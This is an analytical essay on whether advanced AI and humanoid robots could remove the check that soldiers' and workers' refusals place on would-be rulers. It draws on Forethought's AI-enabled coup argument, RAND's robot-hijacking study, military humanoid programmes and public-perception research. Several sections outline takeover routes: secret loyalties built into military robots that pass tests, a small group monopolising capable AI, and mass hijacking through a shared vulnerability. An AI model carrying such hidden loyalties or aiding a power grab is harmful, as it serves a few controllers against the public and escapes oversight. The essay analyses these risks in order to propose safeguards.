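### When soldiers and workers refuse

Hume described this weakness in "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741). He wrote that a Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". The emperor would have needed other guards to force his own to obey.

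Workers can bring down a ruler even when the soldiers obey. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. Workers went on strike, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank would not give him money. He gave up after four days. Armed men can also refuse, as they did in Moscow in August 1991. The leaders of a coup wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, but its officers would not do it, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

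Refusing an order doesn't always stop it from being carried out. In 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against demonstrators in Beijing. The Chinese leadership removed him and sent in the army, which killed at least several hundred people. Xu was later imprisoned.

The more people a ruler needs, the more likely it is that some will refuse. Suppose a coup needs ten army units and each has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In practice, officers watch one another and many wait to see who is winning, so one public refusal can quickly lead to others. A ruler who expects this may never give the order, so the threat of refusal probably prevents more abuses than historians have recorded.

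### How obedient machines would remove this check

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a tiny group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Seizing or keeping power takes the cooperation of many people.
2. Some of them may refuse.
3. AI and robots become good enough to do these people's work.
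4. The machines obey whoever controls them.
5. That person no longer needs many other people's consent.

One person or a small group could gain control in several ways. A president or general could openly replace officials and soldiers with machines that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty to himself into military robots, which would pass every test and then obey him after the army deployed them. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, persuade, break into computers and design weapons until nobody could stop the group.

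Software alone could replace many planners, censors and clerks, but replacing the men who guard a ministry or clear crowds from a square takes robots. A coup plotter might not need to automate the whole army, though. Davidson and colleagues point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

The fourth step assumes that engineers can make machines reliably do what their controllers want. The better engineers get at preventing robots from pursuing their own goals, the more useful the robots become to a dictator.

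The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the page for a podcast interview with Davidson, gives the estimated chance of an AI-enabled coup as 10% over the next 30 years. This is equivalent to a constant risk of about 0.35% a year, though most of the risk almost certainly falls in the later years because the argument depends on machines that don't exist yet. The figure is a judgement about something that has never happened, and other people could reasonably give a very different one.

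### Robots that refuse illegal orders

Davidson and colleagues propose restoring the check by designing AI systems, including military ones, to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They say developers should let outsiders test AI systems for secret loyalties, protect the systems against tampering, and share their most capable models with several institutions instead of keeping them for a few insiders. They also say governments should set rules for their own use of AI and buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

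An army's robots would be harder to take over if they came from several companies. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a plotter has a 10% chance of secretly gaining control of any one company's robots. If the army buys all its robots from one company, he has a 10% chance of controlling the army. If it buys equal fleets from three companies and he needs to control at least two fleets, his chance falls to 2.8%. This assumes the companies are independent. If they all use the same underlying AI model, a flaw or hidden instruction in that model could give him all three fleets at once.

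Buying from several companies would not stop a president who lawfully commands every fleet. Stopping him requires either a divided chain of command or robots that can refuse orders. Refusal is hard to engineer because the law is often least clear during a coup. If two people both claim to have won an election, a robot designed to obey the law has to determine whose orders are valid. Human officers face the same problem, but thousands of them can reach different conclusions, while robots running the same program will probably all reach the same one.

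Letting robots refuse orders they judge illegal also conflicts with the wish to keep people in charge, because a robot would sometimes overrule its commander and might be wrong. The best compromise is probably a robot that does nothing when it doubts an order is legal, since an inactive robot can't storm a parliament. An army would still worry that an enemy could create such doubts during a battle.

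### Objections to the argument

Human soldiers have often been a poor safeguard. They have carried out massacres when ordered to, and some have looted and taken revenge without orders. A robot that reliably followed the laws of war could be an improvement. But this is an argument only for robots with those limits built in, and the government buying them chooses the limits. In the play *R.U.R.*, robot soldiers kill 700,000 civilians because nobody has given them a reason to refuse.

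If robots replaced soldiers, the mechanics, power workers and parts suppliers who kept them running could still refuse to cooperate. However, a coup can be over in days, and robots with charged batteries and a stock of spares might work for weeks before a strike at a gearbox factory affected them. Whoever controlled the robots could also use them against the strikers.

The plotter also has to trust his machines. A dictator who has dismissed his human guards has nobody to protect him if the robots malfunction, obey a hidden programmer or pursue aims of their own. That risk might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but it does little to protect everyone else, because if he went ahead and his trust was misplaced, the machines or the hidden programmer would have the power he had gathered.

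The weakest step in the argument is the claim that machines can replace soldiers and police officers, because in 2026 no robot can do the whole of either job.

### Musk's "robot army"

On a call with Tesla's investors in October 2025, Elon Musk raised the question of who should control a large fleet of robots. Investing.com published the transcript under the heading *Intel, Ford and Target rise premarket; Deckers slumps*. Asked about the difficulties of bringing the Optimus humanoid to market, Musk discussed the design of its hands and then his voting rights. He asked whether shareholders could simply remove him at some point if he built "this enormous robot army". He said he wanted "not control, but a strong influence", and would not feel comfortable building the robots without it.

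He was asking shareholders to approve a pay package worth up to a trillion dollars in Tesla stock. Futurism reports that he held about 13% of the company and wanted 25%, and that the package's targets included a million Optimus robots. Later in the call, he interrupted his chief financial officer to return to the subject. According to Bloomberg's *Musk Hijacks Tesla Earnings Call to Vouch for His Pay Plan* (2025), he wanted enough votes to sway the company's decisions, but few enough that shareholders could still fire him if he went insane. Shareholders approved the package the next month.

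Musk probably meant "army" as a figure of speech for a very large number of robots. He spoke of robots as surgeons and workers that would end poverty, and mentioned no weapons. He also asked for less than a majority of the votes, and accepted in principle that others should be able to dismiss him.

Still, Musk treated the robots as a source of power that would outlast his job, and worried about who would inherit it. The only check he discussed was a vote by Tesla's shareholders. The people who would live and work beside the robots have no vote unless they own shares, so they would have little control over power of the kind Pettit objects to. On the same call, Musk promised that a software update would make millions of Tesla cars already on the road fully self-driving. Tesla had not yet done this, but a maker that can add a new ability to machines it has already sold can presumably also change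 whom they obey.

### Humanoids in the armed forces

Armies are studying humanoids more seriously than they are using them. In September 2026, Reuters published a review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and other records. It found that Chinese military institutions were testing humanoids against battlefield requirements, trying to buy robots and the technology to train them, and studying how they could work alongside troops, but found no evidence that China had placed an armed humanoid in an operational unit.

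The most detailed plan comes from researchers at a test centre of China's National University of Defense Technology. In an August 2025 paper, they modelled an assault on an enemy-held building. Two teams of soldiers shared six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, and cleared the building room by room. The researchers assumed equipment they thought could be available in five to ten years. They did not specify which weapons the robots would carry, when they could fire, or what they should do if they met civilians.

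The purchases that Reuters found were small, on the scale of a research programme. The Chinese military invited bids for a single humanoid in May 2025, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect and label data for training humanoids. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled the earlier orders. If the research succeeds, China has an unusually large industry to draw on, since its companies shipped about 95% of the world's humanoids in 2025.

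Chinese military writers have discussed more ambitious uses for humanoids than the purchases suggest. In July 2025, an article in PLA Daily, the army's newspaper, suggested that humanoids could move from supporting roles to "primary combat", and discussed letting them fire on a living target once a person had verified the target. Wang Yonghua of China's Academy of Military Sciences was more cautious. He listed unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence, and expected humanoids to spread through the army only if engineers solved these problems and factories could make the robots cheaply in large numbers.

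In 2025, the US Army launched a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities". Possible roles included reconnaissance, clearing obstacles, handling hazardous materials, and attack and defence in cities. Up to ten finalists were due to test their robots with military experts in 2026, and the Army offered as much as $1.25 million for follow-on contracts, which is very little by military standards. In the war in Ukraine, robots already carry supplies and retrieve casualties, and semi-autonomous drones have transformed reconnaissance and attack.

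People would steer some military humanoids, and these operators could still refuse to fire, though remote control would remove their fear of being shot. The Chinese state arms maker Norinco, for example, offers a remote-control system for its Fuxi humanoid, which it advertises for sentry duty, patrols and reconnaissance. If each robot needs its own operator, a ruler with a thousand robots needs a thousand willing people. This check on the ruler weakens when one person can direct dozens of robots, and largely disappears when the robots can carry out a general order by themselves.

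Official promises of human control don't stop people from using robots to dominate others. China's defence ministry said in March 2026 that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control, and US policy requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Such rules are meant to prevent machines from killing people by mistake or on their own initiative, for example by failing to recognise that a soldier is surrendering. They don't address a general who orders his robots to arrest the government, because the robots would still be under human control.

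### Whether soldiers need legs

Armies may gain little from giving robots a human shape. Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Reuters that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper for simple reconnaissance and supply missions, and easier to deploy in large numbers. She thinks humanoids could be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships, where a robot may have to climb, move through tight spaces and handle objects.

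Under Lanchester's formula, a force's fighting strength in open ground rises with the square of its numbers. Suppose an army can buy five tracked robots for the price of one humanoid (an invented ratio). The humanoid would have to be 25 times as effective as each tracked robot to be worth the money. The formula doesn't apply on a staircase, where the five tracked robots couldn't all attack at once and might not be able to climb.

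A humanoid with good hands would suit a police state better than a drone would, because ruling people involves different work from defeating an army. A drone can kill a man or watch his street, but it can't search his flat, take down a barricade or put him in a cell. A Chinese university's 2025 robot competition included identity checks, discipline inspections and security patrols at military bases, which resemble police work more than combat.

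Even there, a ruler could manage without humanoids. Most people obey an armed drone without having to be dragged away, and a few loyal police could make the arrests while machines protected them. With humanoids, he would need fewer loyal police. But they would not be the first machines to help him, and they will probably not be the most important, because they are taking longer than drones to become useful.

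### Millions of robots with a shared weakness

A plotter might not have to build or buy a fleet of robots if they could take over robots that other people own. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, warns that millions of robots in homes, streets and workplaces could share a vulnerability. An attacker who found it might take command of many of them at once. Researchers have already shown that it is possible to hijack a robot, meaning to take command of it without its owner's permission.

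The RAND paper is mainly about robots combined with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. AGI could help an attacker break into robots and then direct large numbers of them intelligently. Vermeer and colleagues rank the possible results by severity and by who is behind them:

| Who controls the robots | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophe |
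|---|---|---|---|---|
| An individual | Stalking, extortion | Isolated assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| An organised group | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| A hostile state | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency | General warfare |

The scale measures harm rather than dominance. Intimidation, the mildest column, may come closest to it, because someone who knows that a stranger can hurt her through her household robot may obey him for years. To turn a large attack into lasting rule, a hijacker would have to keep control of the robots while owners switched them off, companies repaired the software and the army responded.

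Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to protect people from them. The comparison is less alarming than it sounds because it sets projections of robots worldwide against the US federal workforce, and it counts drones and vehicles as well as machines with arms. Humanoids are still a tiny share of the total. Vermeer and colleagues themselves say that a hacked vacuum cleaner can do very little.

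Human shape matters more to an attacker who takes over other people's robots than it does to an army, because the attacker can use only the abilities that owners have already paid for. Humanoids appeal to customers because they can open doors, use tools and do many jobs, and an attacker would gain those same abilities. Vermeer and colleagues call humanoids "the epitome of a general system" and consider general-purpose robots more dangerous than specialised ones for this reason.

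### What restrictions would cost

Vermeer and colleagues suggest that manufacturers design each robot with only the abilities its job requires. A robot that never handles objects needs no hands, and one that helps elderly people can have a limited grip. They also suggest limiting the computing power on board, so that a robot can't run a very capable AI model by itself.

Other proposals would limit who can control a robot and how it can be used. A robot would accept software updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station, and wireless signals only from authorised sources. AGI could not run its controls or reprogram it without a person's approval. The robot would have a safe shutdown mode, and authorities could steer it away from danger if it were faulty or hijacked. Civilian robots could not carry weapons, and the most capable kinds might be banned from sensitive places.

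Restricting a robot's abilities to make it safer also makes it less useful. A household robot with a weak grip can't pinch anyone badly, but it also can't open a tight jar or lift a person who has fallen. If a rule makes a company buy three specialised robots instead of one general-purpose robot, the company pays more and may lose business to a foreign competitor that doesn't face the rule. Vermeer and colleagues conclude that a country could adopt few, if any, broad restrictions without economic regret. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks in most settings, and want strict limits only for the most dangerous combinations of abilities and places.

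A ban would also be hard to enforce. Inspectors could not examine millions of robots, criminals would ignore the rules, and an honest company might follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. Governments would have to agree on the need for a ban before any disaster had happened. Vermeer and colleagues still want work on the rules to begin now, because changing a design is much cheaper before millions of people have bought it.

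Some of these measures would make a hijacking harder but a coup easier. If every robot obeys an authorised controller, whoever appoints the controllers gains a way to send commands to every robot in the country. That would help to stop a hijacker, but it would equally help a president who wanted to switch off his opponents' robots and keep his own. A safer version would let the authorities stop a robot but not give it new tasks, and would require more than one institution to approve a mass shutdown, though it would be slower in an emergency. The RAND paper is mostly about attacks by outsiders, so it doesn't have to address this conflict.

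### Where the law is thinnest

Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, take a wider view that includes what owners might lawfully do with their own robots. They divide the risks into four classes and compare them with existing rules in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom:

| Class of risk | Examples | Existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate attacks, accidents | Safety rules for machinery, self-driving cars and drones |
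| Informational | Spying, false information | Data protection law and the EU's AI Act |
| Economic | Lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power | Very few, mainly limited protection for workers who lose their jobs |
| Social | Bias, unclear liability, emotional dependence | Patchy, and often voluntary |

Existing law is most developed for accidents and weakest for dominance. Perlo and colleagues found a serious lack of rules on concentrated power for ordinary robots, self-driving cars and AI software. They fear that employers who own robots will have less reason to listen to workers, that customers will come to depend on the owners for goods and services, and that this power could eventually help someone carry out a coup. Governments could also use robots to conduct surveillance and threaten protesters.

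Even the rules on physical safety have gaps. An EU regulation on machinery prohibits machines from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space", which is easier to check for a factory arm than for a humanoid meant to do any household job. The EU's rules also differ on how long a robot's safety records must be kept, with one law requiring a year and another at least six months. It is often unclear which regulator would certify a general-purpose robot, or who would be liable if one company made its body and another supplied its AI.

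Perlo and colleagues recommend more safety research, compulsory testing before a robot goes on sale, clearer liability and faster development of industry standards. They also want each robot to come with a description of how its makers trained it and where it may operate. RAND recommends some similar measures, and both want stricter rules for more capable robots in more sensitive places. RAND worries more about hostile states and Chinese suppliers, while Perlo and colleagues give more attention to workers and consumers.

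Testing would do little to prevent concentrated power, because a reliable robot gives its owner more power than an unreliable one. To address that risk, Perlo and colleagues suggest targeted taxes and support for people whose jobs disappear. Both could help keep wealth and influence from concentrating in a few companies, but they admit that the proposals are still vague.

They also deal mainly with civilian robots, and say that military and police robots need separate, urgent attention. A tax on robot owners would not restrain a government that owned the robots. Parliaments and courts could restrain it by limiting how many robots any one office commands, refusing to pay for more, and requiring human officers to approve their use against citizens. Those limits would have to be in place before the robots were deployed, while the government still needed people who could refuse orders.

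## How the public, the press and policymakers see strong robots

Hearing that robots outperform people doesn't reliably make the robots seem threatening. In experiments, people's reactions also depended on whether the robot looked almost human and whether it could disobey. Policymakers have mostly written rules that treat robots as machines that might injure someone.

### Robots that outperform people

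Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues tested how a robot's appearance and ability affect people's reactions in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat* (2016). They recruited 331 Americans online and kept the 311 who spent long enough on the task to have watched a four-minute video.

The documentary-style video included an interview with one of two robots, Geminoid HI-2 or NAO. Geminoid HI-2 is an android, a robot made to look like a real person, with hair, skin and clothes. NAO has a head, arms and legs but is obviously a machine. The researchers filmed the two robots to look about the same size and gave them the same voice.

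Some participants heard that the new robots could outperform people at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving. The others heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements about two kinds of threat. "Realistic" threats concern jobs, resources and safety, as in "In the long run, robots pose a direct threat to human safety and wellbeing." Identity threats concern what makes people special, as in "Technological advancements in the area of robotics are threatening to human uniqueness." Participants also rated their support for publicly funded robotics research from 1 to 10.

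| Robot in the video | Realistic threat | Identity threat | Support for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms people | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with people | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid that outperforms people | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with people | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

The claim that the android outperformed people raised both kinds of threat by about 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The same claim about the humanoid made no statistically significant difference to either. The interaction between appearance and ability explained only about 2% of the variation in people's answers, so most of it must have had other causes, such as opinions they already held.

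The humanoid result matters more here, because the robots that sprint and lift boxes look much more like NAO than like Geminoid. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that people may see such a robot as a useful machine under human control. But participants watched a robot talk about its abilities, which is less alarming than watching one kick. They also heard about chess and weightlifting together, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would react to strength alone.

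The scale for realistic threats has a similar problem, because someone who fears losing a job and someone who fears being hurt by a robot could get the same score. Fear for human identity is easier to separate, although people who scored high on one kind of threat tended to score high on both (a correlation of 0.65). Support for research fell more steeply as perceived realistic threat rose (−0.45) than as perceived identity threat rose (−0.30).

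### Robots that can disobey

In a later experiment, reported in *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans robots performing various tasks. They presented the robots to some participants as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to the rest as able only to follow commands. People who saw the supposedly autonomous robots felt more of both kinds of threat, had more negative attitudes towards robots, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped explain the change in attitudes, but realistic threats often explained more of it.

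The autonomous robots were described as both working alone and ignoring orders. A robot can do the first without the second, as a robot vacuum cleaner does, so people may have minded the disobedience more than the autonomy. That would be sensible, since a machine that people can't command is closer to dominating them than one that is merely strong. Robots that only follow commands apparently reassured people, even though a dictator would want such robots.

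### Robots that look human

Müller, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *I, Robot*, asked 55 students, mostly women and on average 19 years old, to rate photographs of 12 robots for the damage they might do to people and human identity. On a scale from 1 to 7, androids averaged 4.12. Humanoids averaged 2.56, not much more than the 2.02 for robots that looked like plain machines. Androids seemed more damaging because they blurred the line between people and machines, and a second study with 60 students found the same pattern.

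These results replicate earlier research on appearance, but "damage" here had little to do with physical injury. One statement, for example, was about whether the robot could damage relations between people. Students who believed a robot could think or feel tended to perceive more damage, but unlike appearance, this belief didn't explain the blurring.

Superior mental abilities can also be unsettling. In two online experiments with 335 and 536 people, Grundke found that robots able to read human minds struck people as eerie. They disliked emotion-reading robots less, perhaps because humans read emotions too.

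The claim that ability and appearance work together has less support than the finding about appearance alone. No direct replication of the 2016 experiment seems to have appeared, and *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reports a shortage of pictures and videos suitable for independent replications in this field. *Perceived Robot Threats Reduce Pro-Social Tendencies* (Xu, Zhang and Yu, 2025) reused the 2016 video method, but to study how the perceived threat affects the way people treat one another. In that experiment, 270 participants were less inclined to help others when robots seemed more threatening. In another, with 400 participants, the effect applied to helping outsiders but not members of the participants' own group. Alarming stories about robots may therefore make people less willing to help others, even if the robots never harm anyone.

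Contact with a robot seems to reduce the fear a little. *I Can See it in Your Eyes* (2021) reports that people's average threat rating fell from 1.87 in their first session with a robot to 1.67 in their third. In *Are humanoid robots creepy?*, Cone and McLoughlin (2025) expect that future generations may find a household robot no more threatening than a toaster oven. They may be right, but familiarity doesn't reduce a robot's weight or the force with which it can fall.

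### What people worry about in practice

Outside the laboratory, people's worries are more ordinary. *Robots in the City* (2026) includes comments from 15 Koreans about what makes a street feel safe, and several were uneasy about humanoids. A woman in her thirties couldn't tell what a humanoid was there to do, and a woman in her twenties said it would be very scary to meet one at night. One man thought a humanoid might malfunction and hurt someone, but that a delivery robot was unlikely to hurt anyone.

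*Public Evaluation on Potential Social Impacts of Fully Autonomous Cybernetic Avatars* (2025) surveyed 333 visitors to a public demonstration of robots that did physical tasks without supervision. The visitors were interested in having such robots at home and at work, but their main concern was that the robots would not finish tasks consistently. They worried less about cost and human-like interaction.

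Appearance came up again in *Public Acceptance of Cybernetic Avatars in the service sector* (2025), a survey in Dubai. Some people thought human-like robots would be easier to relate to, especially for children. Others found them creepy, objected on religious grounds, or wanted to be able to recognise a robot from a distance.

None of these results shows what the general public thinks. The Korean survey had 25 participants, and visitors to a robot demonstration are probably more interested in robots than most people. A representative poll would be more useful, but its wording would matter a great deal, because people who agree that robots threaten human safety "in the long run" may still be happy to have one carry their shopping.

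### Five ways to frame the problem

Public discussion describes the dangers of robots in at least five ways. Each draws attention to some links between strength and dominance and away from others:

| Framing | What people notice | What they may miss | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot uprising | Speed, force and fighting skill | Owners, power supplies and ordinary accidents | Limit robots' strength or make them easy to stop |
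| Misaligned mind | AI whose aims conflict with people's | The physical work that lasting control requires | Make AI's aims safer and restrict its access |
| Dangerous product | Falls, crushing and faults | Harm from a robot that works exactly as its owner wants | Testing, certification and liability |
| Labour problem | Lost jobs and lower pay | Armies, police and control of software | Retraining and income support |
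| Governance lag | How slowly governments notice and respond | Governments that misuse robots themselves | Compulsory reports and automatic responses |

### Kicks, records and falls

The story of a robot uprising goes back to the play *R.U.R.*, but robot makers' own videos now add new images to it. Tangermann's *If the War Against the Machines Is Fought Via Martial Arts* describes a video of Unitree's H2, a humanoid 1.8 metres tall, kicking watermelons to pieces and sending two punching bags spinning. One kick passes close to an engineer's head. Another Chinese company, EngineAI, has a robot called the T800, which shares its name with the machine in the *Terminator* films. The company showed the robot kicking its chief executive in the stomach.

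Tangermann jokes that people would lose a fist fight with such machines, but his article also contains good reasons not to worry about one. He expects a real war to involve modern weapons, so kicks would hardly matter. He also wonders whether the H2 can pick up a dirty sock, and notes that robots find programmed martial-arts moves much easier than coping with a changing environment.

Sports records invite a similar mistake. A robot that runs 100 metres in 8.64 seconds is a very fast machine, but no one has to obey it. To judge how much the record says about dominance, compare how likely it would be if robots were going to take control with how likely it would be if they were not. Suppose someone gives robot rule a 5% chance. She thinks such a record would be 90% likely if robot rule were coming and 80% likely otherwise, since companies would build fast robots for publicity anyway. Her estimate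 should then rise to:

(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 5.6%

The numbers are invented, but the record should change her mind only slightly because she would have expected it either way. The record is much better evidence that a robot could hurt someone by running into them.

A robot that falls easily is more dangerous to stand beside, so it is also a mistake to see one fall and conclude that robots are safe. Cone and McLoughlin mention a humanoid that fell on its face at its own launch event, and they reasonably take this as a sign that the technology isn't ready. One of the Korean respondents worried about getting close to a humanoid because he had seen on YouTube that humanoids move "like a seizure" when they fall.

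A robot's fall is weak evidence about what future robots will be able to do, too. Most of the robots in Beijing's 2025 half-marathon failed to finish, but a year later the winning robot beat the human record. People also can't tell from a robot's poor balance who controls its software, or what an AI without a body might do.

### Minds, products and jobs

The Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that works on the risks of powerful technologies, lists the fear of robots among myths about AI. It argues that the main concern is an intelligence whose aims conflict with people's, and that such an intelligence needs only an internet connection, not a body. It also argues that machines could control people by being smarter, as people control tigers.

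The list usefully corrects the picture of armed metal skeletons, since nobody could have predicted the attack on Hugging Face from how well robots run. But the framing could lead people to overlook the spread of robots that might one day do the physical work an AI would need for lasting control.

Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure AI treats a humanoid as a dangerous product. A court or an engineer can investigate his claims without deciding whether a machine could ever want power, so this framing is the easiest to act on. However, a tyrant could still use a robot that had passed every safety test Gruendel wanted.

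Liu (2026) writes in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* that most public debate treats robots as a threat to jobs. Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, accepts that the worry has some basis. China installed 295,045 industrial robots in 2024, 54% of the world total. These figures mostly cover conventional factory robots, and Liu warns that there is still little data on robots that run general AI models.

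Job losses may also be hard to see. In Liu's example, a warehouse brings in mobile robots to move goods while people continue to pick, pack and check them. The warehouse needs fewer hours of human work, but employment statistics may not show this because nobody's job title changes.

Treating robots as a labour issue is also relevant to dominance, because workers whom robots have replaced can no longer strike. Retraining and wage insurance could replace some of their income without restoring the power that striking gave them.

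### The delay between robots and rules

Liu thinks the greater danger is governance lag, the delay between a measurable change in how people use robots and a response from an institution able to deal with it. Responses include new legal duties, formal investigations and money for affected workers, but not speeches or early consultations.

He divides the delay into the time it takes to notice a change, the time institutions take to act, and the time help takes to reach people. Suppose it takes 12 months for robots' takeover of a task to show up in official statistics, six more for regulators to respond, and another six for support to reach workers. Over those two years, output that doubles every six months, as humanoid output recently did, would grow 16-fold. The lengths of these delays are invented, and in practice the delays can overlap.

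Liu proposes four remedies:

- Large users and suppliers of robots in the most exposed industries would regularly report where the machines work, which tasks they do and how human working hours have changed.
- Every company involved, from the maker of the AI model to the final user, would have duties that match how much it controls.
- Governments would act automatically when the figures crossed a set threshold.
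- Funds paid for by employers or by charges on robot use would support affected workers and regions.

Liu offers illustrative thresholds for starting a review. For a warehouse, a review might start if robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while human hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%, or if one company's platform controlled more than half of the automated work in a regional market. Liu admits that companies might manipulate their figures.

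The limit on one company's share is the most relevant to dominance, because it would reveal how many machines depend on the same controller. But reports from warehouses and factories would provide little information about robots in private homes or armies. They would also offer little protection against a government that wanted robot police, because that government would receive them.

Liu's claim that governance lag is the biggest risk is partly a matter of definition. He calls the lag a "risk multiplier", meaning that delay lets other harms become established, and he doesn't claim it will always cause more direct harm than job losses. By that reasoning, slow government could be the biggest risk of almost any technology. His historical examples provide only modest support. Unemployment in Germany rose from just under 1.3 million in 1929 to more than 6 million by early 1932, but Liu says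 slow institutions were only one of several causes of the country's political breakdown.

### Which framings have influenced the law

The clearest documented link is between the framing of robots as dangerous products and technical standards, such as the one ISO is writing for robots that balance. Liu compared existing rules and found that machinery law and robot standards deal mainly with physical hazards. However, the kicking and sprinting robots of 2026 can't have inspired the EU's machinery regulation, which dates from 2023 and replaced a 2006 directive.

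Any influence of the uprising story on robot policy is conjecture. The threat experiments show that frightening descriptions can reduce people's stated support for research, but that may not lead to changes in votes or budgets, and neither experiment followed what politicians did. Politicians might respond to public fear by restricting robots, or they might buy more because they fear another country will get them first.

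Governments show little sign yet of moving faster because of worry about delay. China published a system of standards for humanoids and embodied AI in February 2026, but Liu points out that it doesn't require regular reports on where robots work or how they affect workers. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act, postponing the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027, or until August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Liu's reporting rules, automatic thresholds and funds remain proposals.
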